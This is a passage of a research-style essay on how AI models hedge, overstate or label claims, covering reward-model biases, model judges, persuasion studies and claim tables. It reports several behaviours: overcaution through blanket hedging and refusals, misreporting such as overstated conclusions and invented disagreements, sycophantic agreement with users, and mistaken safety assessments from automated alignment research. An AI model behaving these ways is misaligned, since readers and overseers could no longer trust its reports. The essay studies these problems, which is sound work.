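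P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

If each of the six factors is 80%, a figure invented for illustration, their product is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A writer could accurately put "probably" beside every premise and then wrongly put it beside the conclusion. Checking each hedge separately might miss this mistake.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, but Thorstad's version drops the conditions. If a reader gives each premise a 90% chance separately, the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from 40% (if exactly one premise is false whenever the argument fails) to 90% (if the premises are always true or false together). A writer who simply multiplies the numbers gets about 53%, which is right if the premises are independent but could otherwise be far off in either direction.

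The same arithmetic can make a sound argument look weak. Someone who splits six premises into twelve and gives each a cautious 90% gets 0.9¹², or about 28%, even if the new steps add no doubt. The conclusion may also be true for reasons the argument leaves out. A low probability for the whole chain therefore means the argument gives limited support, and a writer should say so without implying that the conclusion is false.

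### Surveys as a yardstick

Researchers can find out whether a conceptual claim is contested by surveying specialists. For the PhilPapers survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 what they believed about major philosophical questions. In 2009, they also asked what respondents thought other philosophers believed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) used the same approach with researchers in language technology. It focused on controversies where researchers may misjudge what their colleagues believe, for example because of social media or a few dominant voices.

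Such surveys count each person once, which could correct a weakness of language models. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that when models imitate a community such as physicists, their outputs reflect the views in their training texts. Prolific authors therefore count for more than colleagues who publish little.

A headcount of specialists is the right way to check the label "contested", because that label describes agreement. A headcount can't justify "established" on its own, because it doesn't measure support, an objection close to Harris's criticism of the climate panel's ratings. A majority can believe something for bad reasons, and philosophers may learn their views from their teachers. Specialists' opinions are better evidence about the arguments if the specialists have considered the question independently.

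The choice of specialists also affects the result. People who already find an argument for AI risk convincing may be more likely to make a career of studying it, so a survey of risk specialists could overstate agreement among all the people able to judge the argument. A survey of all AI researchers would include many who have never examined it. Thorstad notes that many AI researchers have expressed sympathy in surveys with claims about existential risk. This is a good reason not to call the concern fringe, but it doesn't show which premises those researchers accept.

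Asking about individual steps would be more informative, but a majority can accept each step without a majority accepting all of them. Suppose 90 specialists consider an argument with two premises. Thirty accept both, thirty accept only the first and thirty accept only the second. Each premise has a majority of 60 to 30, but only 30 specialists have reason to accept the conclusion on the basis of this argument. A model that reported "most experts accept both premises" could easily mislead readers into thinking most experts accept the argument.

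### Can models judge arguments?

A model must recognise a weak argument to label it correctly. Cooper and colleagues tested this ability with 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. People gave each critique an overall score and rated it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target and whether its claims were correct. Models then rated the same critiques.

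One of the positions is a deliberately odd argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the argument fails because the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three people gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "excellent". The better critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because calling all her beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

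Cooper and colleagues measured how often models put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when the human scores were further apart:

| Judge | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

GPT-5 made less than half the error of random scoring, but people did better. On a second measure, which compares the ratings themselves, GPT-5 differed from the main rater by an average of 0.208 on critiques where a second person differed by 0.139. Letting models reason longer before answering made little difference, slightly improving Claude Opus 4.1's ranking and slightly worsening Claude Sonnet 4's. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that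 it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

The models may look better on this test than they are. Most model-written critiques in the collection are weak and the team's long ones are almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising the style. One person also supplied most of the ratings. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better.

Other tests give mixed results. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 open-weight models which of two arguments was better. The best model agreed only moderately with people (kappa 0.49). In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a larger model's ratings correlated with three experts' ratings at 0.45 to 0.47, while the experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.43 to 0.55. By that measure, the model agreed with the experts about as well as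 they agreed with each other, but none of these figures is high.

Judging the quality of an argument is also different from being persuaded by that quality. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models acting as judges respond to legal arguments. The quality of the substantive arguments had a statistically significant effect in fewer than a third of the set-ups, and the study draws no general conclusion from this.

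An AI can write convincing philosophical prose without having good philosophical judgement. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reports that even GPT-3 could imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett well enough to convince many non-specialists, although professionals noticed differences. Non-specialists, who depend most on labels, are therefore also the least able to tell when the argument behind a label is an imitation.

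### Conceptual work by research agents

These weaknesses matter more if AI systems do alignment research themselves. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He suggests automating a great deal of that work first and using the results to help automate "conceptual alignment research" safely. In a reply to a comment on the essay, he adds that people have a better record of evaluating work in ordinary science than in "philosophy/futurism".

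Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AIs doing this research could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. One such task is deciding what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty, and argue that it is a good substitute.

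A safety report might therefore contain an established result, "the model answered honestly in 99% of tests", followed by a conceptual claim, "so it is safe to deploy". If the report gives both sentences the same label, the second seems as certain as the first. This is the same mistake as treating Turner and colleagues' theorem as proof of a catastrophe, except that here it makes a system look safer. Carlsmith's distinction suggests that such reports should label the parts that someone can check by experiment or proof separately from the parts that depend on judgement.

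### Testing whether hedges follow the arguments

The studies described here test how models judge arguments, but none tests whether the hedges in a model's own prose match the strength of the arguments. A model might rate a premise as weak when asked and still state it firmly in an essay. It might also hedge every philosophical sentence because philosophers often do, in which case readers could not use the hedges to distinguish weak arguments from strong ones.

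An experiment could separate these possibilities by using pairs of arguments. Each pair would have the same topic, conclusion and length, but one argument would contain a flaw, such as a premise that assumes the conclusion. Three specialists would rate the support for each step without seeing each other's ratings. Models would then write a short report on each argument without being told to look for flaws, and human readers would score from 0 to 100 how certain each step sounds. The main result would be

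difference = average certainty of sound steps − average certainty of flawed steps

Suppose a model's sound steps score 72 and its flawed ones 70. Its hedges are nearly useless for telling the two apart, however thoughtful the reports seem. If the scores are 75 and 45, readers can learn a lot from the wording. Because the topics are the same within each pair, a model couldn't produce the larger gap just by hedging more about consciousness than about voting systems.

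Some pairs should also combine a bad argument for a popular conclusion with a good argument for an unpopular one. If a model hedges only the unpopular conclusions, its labels reflect opinion rather than the quality of the arguments. Researchers would need new arguments as well as famous ones, because a model could recall published criticisms of a famous argument.

Collecting the ratings would be time-consuming but practical. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At 10 minutes per step, three specialists could each rate the same 200 steps in about 100 hours total. They would probably disagree about some steps, and the researchers should report those separately, because readers may want a model to hedge where specialists disagree.

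## Why models hedge as they do: training, graders and readers

A common explanation for badly placed hedges is that developers train models to please whoever grades them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to write text that looks like knowledge. The general version of the argument has four premises:

1. Models learn to hedge from human text, where hedges serve precision, self-protection and politeness.
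2. Graders, whether people or models, score the style of an answer as well as its content.
3. Graders can't check most of the claims they read.
4. Training reinforces whatever scores well.

If all four are true, training will strengthen whichever style the graders prefer, firm or cautious, whether or not it fits the evidence.

### Before and after training on ratings

Zhou and colleagues tested the first and last premises in 2023 by comparing models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text used more hedges than boosters, while those also trained on human ratings did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, a version trained on example answers but not on ratings still favoured hedges, which suggests that the ratings caused the change. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between versions, and all of these models are now old.

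Hedges and boosters still gave some information about accuracy. Across nine models, answers with a booster were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge. But almost half of the answers with a booster were wrong.

### What raters and reward models prefer

People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then scores new answers.

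Raters seem to dislike hedges only slightly. In four collections of raters' choices between texts, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. A hedged text was therefore chosen about 47% of the time, compared with 48% for a text with a booster (a phrase that expresses certainty). Even this small effect may reflect the answers' quality rather than their style, because people hedge more when they know less.

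A reward model trained on these collections reacted much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so that its scores could reflect only style. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also found that reward models gave higher ratings to answers with a high confidence score attached.

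Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including some of the best available. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers whose correctness they knew. A sensible grader would rank the four kinds of answer like this:

right and firm ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and firm

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated firmly than when it was hedged. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy in picking the right answer over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

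The reward models' bias against hedging was fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between each model's activations for hedged and firm versions of the same answers to find a direction that tracks hedging, then removed the part of each answer's activations that lay along it. Afterwards, every model scored firm wording higher on questions where it had picked the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it had picked a wrong one. The models therefore had some information about which answers were doubtful, but the bias had hidden it.

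Fein and colleagues didn't train any language models with these rewards. To test the fourth premise directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and see which copy's hedges better matched the evidence.

Attempts to fix other habits may also remove hedges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers removes hedging, because hedges make answers longer. This is plausible, but the paper didn't test it directly, and its experiments used only one dataset, one reward model and one language model.

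### Claims that graders can't check

A rater can look up the capital of Mauritania in seconds, but checking one conclusion in a research report may require reading dozens of papers. None of the experiments described here measures how often raters try to check such conclusions.

A simple model shows why checking matters. Suppose a grader deducts h points for any hedge and L points for a firm claim that it finds to be false. If p is the probability that the claim is true and q is the probability that the grader checks it, hedging pays when

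q(1 − p)L > h

Let h be 1 and L be 10. If the grader checks every claim, a model does best by hedging only those that are less than 90% likely to be true. If the grader checks one claim in five, the model should hedge only those that are less than 50% likely. If the grader checks fewer than one in ten, the model should never hedge, even when a claim is certainly false. A grader who likes modest prose makes h negative, and then the model should hedge everything. When a model hedges nothing or everything, readers can't tell from the wording which claims to trust.

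Real graders don't fit this model exactly, and may also deduct points for a hedged claim that turns out to be false. But judging by the model, better checking could improve hedges even if graders still preferred firm prose.

### Model reviewers and hedged papers

Models increasingly grade text, including research papers. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether hedges affect the scores. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. It produced a confident version and a hedged version of each, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6.

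Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10:

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores (confident / hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
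| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

The average differences are mostly small, but they can change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%.

To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had software edit the rewrites and gave the edited versions to three of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores in all three. Removing boosters from the confident versions had a clear effect only on Claude. Adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered scores in all three, which a simple preference for confidence can't explain. The software inserted words by rule, so it may have lowered scores by producing awkward combinations such as "may clearly".

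All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the versions differed in tone and not in the quality of the research. Clumsy wording probably doesn't explain this, because three of the models rated the two versions about equally clear.

The hedged versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so the test shows that models penalise heavy hedging but gives little evidence of how they treat an occasional "may". Confident rewriting raised scores above the original paper's for only two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. Claude and Gemini scored the original versions higher than the confident ones.

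The reviewers may have had good reason to mark the hedged papers down, because the rewriting added hedges to strong and weak claims alike, and many were unnecessary. A fairer test would compare a version that hedges only the weak claims with one that hedges only the strong claims. A reviewer that judged hedges against the evidence would prefer the first version, while one that penalised any hedging would mark down both.

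### Caution that costs nothing

Models sometimes hedge too much, as when they call a question "deeply nuanced" and say no more, and a dislike of hedges can't explain this. Some of this caution may persist because nothing in training discourages it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that when a developer rewards only correct answers, the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model could put "possibly" in front of every right answer without reducing its reward.

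The same paper analyses rewards that do depend on stated confidence. If a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward under one of these schemes is

E = [(kp + 1) ln(kc + 1) − kc] / [(k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k]

where k is a positive number that the developer chooses. The average reward is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by being honest. Suppose k is 10 and an answer is 60% likely to be right. Stating 60% earns 0.47 on average, stating 90% earns 0.43 and stating 30% earns 0.41. Overstating by 30 points therefore costs less than understating by 30, which the paper calls an overconfidence bias. A scheme like this needs questions with known answers, so it can't directly teach a model how to hedge a contested claim in a literature review.

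Refusals, disclaimers and "it depends" answers are safe for a different reason: they contain little that a grader could mark as false. "Reed beds may help in some lakes" is true whatever the trial results, and a refusal makes no claim about reed beds. A grader who looks only for errors or harm will penalise neither. A grader who also wants a useful answer will penalise both, and *The Polite Liar* holds that raters penalise refusals. Blanket caution should therefore be most common where developers fear a harmful answer more than an unhelpful one, such as in medicine or law. This account is plausible, but the experiments described here don't test it.

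Developers say they want neither habit. In its constitution, Anthropic sets rules for contested questions and also asks Claude to be calibrated about its own confidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues considered the same order sensible, though theirs did not include "no answer". A reward model that scores confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones would train a model against this guidance.

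### What readers do with a hedge

Readers can learn to use hedges if the hedges are accurate. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play 50 rounds of a quiz about obscure capital cities. In each round, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to rely on it or look it up later, and then learned whether they had chosen well. When boosters came only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, participants soon relied on 99% of the boosted answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

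A few misplaced marks did a lot of damage. Two further groups of 25 each saw five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds, after which all the marks were accurate:

| Misleading answers | Good decisions in the misleading phase | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with boosters | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges did more harm at first than misplaced boosters, but people recovered once the marks improved. After misplaced boosters, they never fully recovered and became slightly more likely to rely on hedged answers. These results may overstate how well ordinary readers would do, because Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Readers of a research report also don't usually find out which claims were wrong, so they have much less chance to learn how a model uses its hedges.

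Hedges seem to matter less when the writer also gives arguments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans.

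The human persuaders in the study used hedging words roughly 40% more often than the models, Claude and DeepSeek v3. The amount of hedging didn't predict whether quiz takers complied, so the result doesn't show that hedging made people less persuasive. The use of extreme words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did predict whether they complied, and Claude used more of these words than people did.

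These language analyses were exploratory, and Liu and colleagues didn't vary the wording while keeping the arguments the same. "Absolutely" may just accompany other features that persuade people, such as length. Claude's side of a chat averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for a human persuader. DeepSeek used extreme words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The list of hedges also included common words such as "about" and "would", which often express no doubt.

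The two experiments may have had different results because a hedge was almost the only clue in the capital-city quiz, whereas in the other experiment the persuaders gave reasons that quiz takers could weigh. A research report is closer to the experiment with persuaders. Neither experiment tested Klein's worry that a separate caveat could make an author more persuasive.

Sounding sure also worked less well over time. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Quiz takers became less compliant after they had held firmly to a right answer while Claude argued against it. But readers can catch an error like this only if they are already fairly sure of the answer, which is unlikely when they are using a report to learn about a new subject.

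### Habits with simpler causes

Training incentives are a good explanation for why older chatbots hedged too little in short answers, because the evidence from ratings, reward models and the change between training stages all supports it. They may also help explain why models change their answers when users push back. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then preferred answers that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Unlike the bias against hedges, this bias was hard to remove, because the correction also made the reward models less likely to prefer agreement with users who were right.

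The overstated conclusions in research reports probably also have more ordinary causes, such as unread sources. Giving two agents full documents and clear instructions more than halved their smoothing without changing their training, so a fixed habit of sounding certain can't account for all of it.

Not every firm wrong answer is due to sycophancy. When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, firm wording matches its confidence. Training it to hedge more would make all its answers sound less sure, including the right ones. To hedge only the wrong answer, it would need better information about the subject.

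## Ways of labelling claims that can be checked

Readers can sometimes tell that a model has hedged a claim badly, though not why, if the text gives them something to check. The label "contested" gives them very little on its own. Adding a reason, as in "contested: two trials disagree", gives them a statement they could check, and naming the trials tells them where to look.

### One claim in four formats

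In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools review the same 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. One of the reviews described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles do too, but Carlson and Ludlam, who first described the mechanism in 1968, defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

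The labels below are invented, but the facts come from the study. One status line for the whole review might say:

> Epistemic status: based on 102 articles. Fairly confident about the weather, less so about the terminology.

A label on the claim itself would look like this:

> The Spanish plume is a warm, moist layer of air (contested).

The writer could add the reason:

> The Spanish plume is a warm, moist layer of air (contested: several articles say this, but the 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer).

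A table would give the claim its own row:

| Claim | Supporting sources | Opposing sources | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Spanish plume is a warm, moist layer of air | Several later articles, each with a page and a quotation | Carlson and Ludlam (1968), with a page and a quotation | Whether later authors redefined the term or misunderstood it |

Without a reason, the label could make readers think that meteorologists disagree about how moist the air is. The reason shows that they disagree about what the word "plume" refers to. A careful writer would then probably drop the label and rewrite the claim as "Carlson and Ludlam defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer", which is established.

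### What a reader can check

| Format | What a reader can check | Cost to the writer | How a model could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One status line | Whether the described work took place, if the software's log is available | A sentence | Copy a typical line |
| A label on each claim | Nothing, without researching the claim | A word per claim | Guess from the topic or the wording |
| A label with its reason | Whether the stated disagreement or gap exists | A clause per claim, and enough reading to write it | Invent a plausible disagreement |
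| A table | Whether each source supports or opposes the claim | A search for both sides, and a row per claim | Fill the cells from abstracts and search extracts |

None of these formats shows what the writer failed to find. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same prompt with two selections from 280 papers on food systems, which overlapped by only 20%. The model's own selection led to a mainstream, politically neutral review, while the researchers' selection led to a critical one. An empty "opposing sources" cell may therefore mean that nobody disagrees, or only that the agent chose papers from one side. Readers could judge this better if the table also listed the agent's searches for opposing evidence.

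Checking a table also takes time. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, and argue that checking a report should take much less effort than producing it. They also propose a measure of how openly a report handles conflict:

contradiction transparency = conflicts reported / conflicts in the sources

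They don't apply these measures to a sample of real reports, and the second measure requires someone to find all the conflicts first. If each row takes ten minutes to check, a table of 60 claims takes ten hours. For most reports, it would be more practical to give reasons for the main claims and use the table only for the few that the conclusion depends on.

### A claim table that didn't restrain the text

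Al Kalbani and colleagues tested a demanding version of these formats with NotebookLM, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5). The prompt told the tools to cite a source and page for every claim, and to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. It also told them not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one, and asked for a closing table listing supporting sources, contradicting sources, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

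NotebookLM still claimed "absolute consensus" when asked about areas of agreement. One of the two expert reviewers noticed that all three tools used unusually strong language in answering that question. The question may have encouraged this, much as asking an agent to pick a winner may encourage smoothing.

Both reviewers, who didn't know which tool had written which text, found the statement labels unclear. The prompt listed the labels without defining them, and the two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each made up its own definition of an inference across articles.

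Both reviewers rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. One gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward well-argued interpretation. This is plausible, but they tested only one prompt, so the tools might have shown as little insight without those rules. The reviewers gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and each tool wrote only one review.

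A table makes quotations much easier to check. In a separate task, the tools filled in a database with one row per article, and each row included a quotation and its page number. A script found that all 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude's matched the articles word for word. NotebookLM had altered 7 of its 101, and fewer than half of its accurate quotations were on the page it gave.

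A quotation can be real and still come from an article that hardly bears on the claim. Of the 84 articles that mention the plume only in passing, Claude wrongly classified 40% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. An agent that makes this error could fill the "supporting sources" column with passing mentions, and every quotation would pass the script's check.

### A structured procedure that was too cautious

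A developer might try to make labels more dependable by using fixed rules to calculate them from the evidence. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) tested this on 16 packages of related AI papers. People had checked 96 conclusions drawn from the packages and rated the support for 61 as moderate and 35 as weak.

In the CalBrief procedure, a model identifies what kind of evidence each paper offers, such as an experiment or a survey, and lists the gaps. The rules then assign a label:

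- "Insufficient evidence" if no paper supports the conclusion.
- "Uncertain" if there is a relevant gap, such as a lack of outside validation, or an unresolved mismatch between what a test measures and what the conclusion claims.
- "Moderate" if papers of at least two complementary kinds support it and no serious gap remains.
- "Weak" otherwise.

Readers can inspect each step, but only 3 of the 96 labels matched the human ratings. The procedure downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions. Labelling every conclusion "moderate" would have matched 61 of the ratings. One of the models, Kimi-K2.6, matched 66 when asked for a label directly, but then readers had no fields to inspect. The fields weren't very reliable either, since the procedure identified the papers' roles correctly only 46% of the time.

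The rules treated narrow claims as weak. If a conclusion is only that a method works on one benchmark, and the papers show exactly that, a lack of evidence from everyday use shouldn't lower its label, but under these rules it often did.

Fu and colleagues looked for the cause by testing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash on the same conclusions. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight:

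| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose between "moderate" and "weak" | 0.53 |
| Add "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as options | 0.22 |
| Also supply information about gaps and scope | 0.22 |
| Full CalBrief procedure | 0.04 |

About 63% of the total drop came from adding the two options. The human ratings used only "moderate" and "weak", so each use of a new option counted as an error, even if the evidence was thin. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the drop therefore doesn't prove the models became worse at judging evidence.

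CalBrief's labels also contained more information than its score suggests. It gave "insufficient evidence" to 33 of the 35 weak conclusions but only 21 of the 61 moderate ones. A reader who took that label to mean "weak" and any other label to mean "moderate" would match the human ratings 73 times out of 96, more often than Kimi-K2.6 did. This rule was chosen with the human ratings already known, so it might do worse on new papers. Real readers would also take "insufficient evidence" literally and wrongly dismiss about a third of the moderate conclusions.

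Fu and colleagues suggest letting models choose from several labels and then merging the labels. Claude Sonnet's best score rose from 0.56 with two options to 0.65 after merging, but the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did not improve.

### Recognising mixed evidence

Some cells of a claim table are harder for models to fill in than others. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave a model 2,335 claims from three public fact-checking collections, each with its evidence, and asked it to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, was missing or was mixed. The model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.5% for always answering "supported".

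The model sent back to the author every claim it didn't classify as supported. These included 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with a problem and 295 of the 900 supported claims. Of the 770 claims it let through, 165 had a problem, so an author who trusted them all would be wrong about roughly one in five.

The model correctly identified only 44 of the 192 claims with mixed evidence. Mixed evidence is the closest of the four categories to "contested", which is a reason to distrust that label in particular. Some of these public collections may also have been in the model's training data, in which case it could do worse on new claims.

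The fact-checking method in *GauntletScore* (2026) counts evidence with a shared origin only once, so ten articles that copied the "moist layer" description from each other would count as one source. It also accepts a contradiction only when two readers agree.

### Scoring the wording against the evidence

A correctly labelled claim can still be worded more strongly than its evidence supports. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how far a claim's wording exceeds the evidence in the same paper. The researchers had eight models extract 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. The models then picked out relevant passages, tables and figures from the rest of each paper and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once using only the paper and once more with each peer review as context. The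 researchers used these scores to train smaller models to do the same job.

One example applies the tool to several wordings of the claim that a model's internal representations of sentences move towards a central point during training. The evidence was the same for each wording. The version with "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several factors scored 0.1.

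The best trained model differed from the reference scores by 0.153 on average. Its concordance correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.323 before training to 0.578 after. The model is accurate enough to distinguish "formally prove" from "suggest", but not a score of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

The reference scores are averages of the eight models' scores, so these figures mostly measure agreement with other models. Two people checked only 30 claims, and the agreement between their ratings and the models' was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

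The tool also checks only one paper at a time, so other papers may contradict a claim that scores near 0. James and colleagues intend a high score to prompt a person to look more closely, not to justify rejecting a paper.

### A second model as checker

A developer can have a second model check the first model's claims against the wider literature. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a checker in *DeepFact* that reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and looks up details in them. With GPT-4.1, it was right about whether a claim was supported for 83.4% of claims from research reports, at a cost of $1.16 per claim. With GPT-5, accuracy rose to 87.2%. Checking ten related claims together with GPT-4.1 reduced the cost to 21 cents each, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

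Human specialists also need help with this task. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level experts check reports in their own fields. The reports contained 143 hidden test claims, 120 of them with deliberate errors. The experts judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, although someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI checkers. No comparison group re-examined the claims without a model's help, so some of this gain may have come from the extra time.

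The checkers rarely misled the experts. In the first of these rounds, the model led them to abandon a correct judgement on 2.8% of the test claims. On another 11.2%, the expert and the model were both wrong from the start, and the expert stayed wrong.

Two models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistake itself, which inflates the scores of weaker models. Using a checker from another company may not solve this, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places.

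Suppose a report contains 20 overstated claims and each checker misses a fifth of them. One checker leaves about four. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, adding a second leaves about one. If both miss the same claims, four still remain, and they look more reliable because two checkers passed them.

The checker may also have seen too little evidence. Rasheed and colleagues note that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether a report is consistent and miss earlier errors. For example, a checker that read only the articles cited for the "moist layer" claim would find that they support it. To catch the mistake, it would have to look for the original definition. A checker that searches independently for opposing evidence and reads full documents should be more useful than one that only rereads the report.

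### Making empty work visible

Even with a good checker, a model can fill in a "verified" column as easily as any other. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) guards against this by preventing the program that creates its table of 420 claims from marking any of them as verified. A separate file records a mechanical check of the claims, and the paper states that no independent person has signed them off, so readers can see which checks are still missing.

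People can also judge the claims themselves. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews, suggests that AI tools can help organise the evidence for each finding even when two researchers assess its strength. This takes more work than automatic labelling, but readers can ask the researchers to defend their decision.

Labels also need updating when the evidence changes. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) lists abandoned claims beside their replacements in its claim table, to keep old results from reappearing in the text.

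A model that writes the report first can choose sources afterwards to justify it. The method in *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) creates an entry for each claim that fixes its source, numbers and permitted strength before any writing starts. In one example, 10,041 statistical links fell to 8 after an adjustment for body mass index, and the entry permits only cautious wording. Each entry also lists forbidden phrases. If NotebookLM's table had forbidden the word "consensus" for claims without evidence of agreement, a plain text search could have found "absolute consensus" before the review reached a reader.
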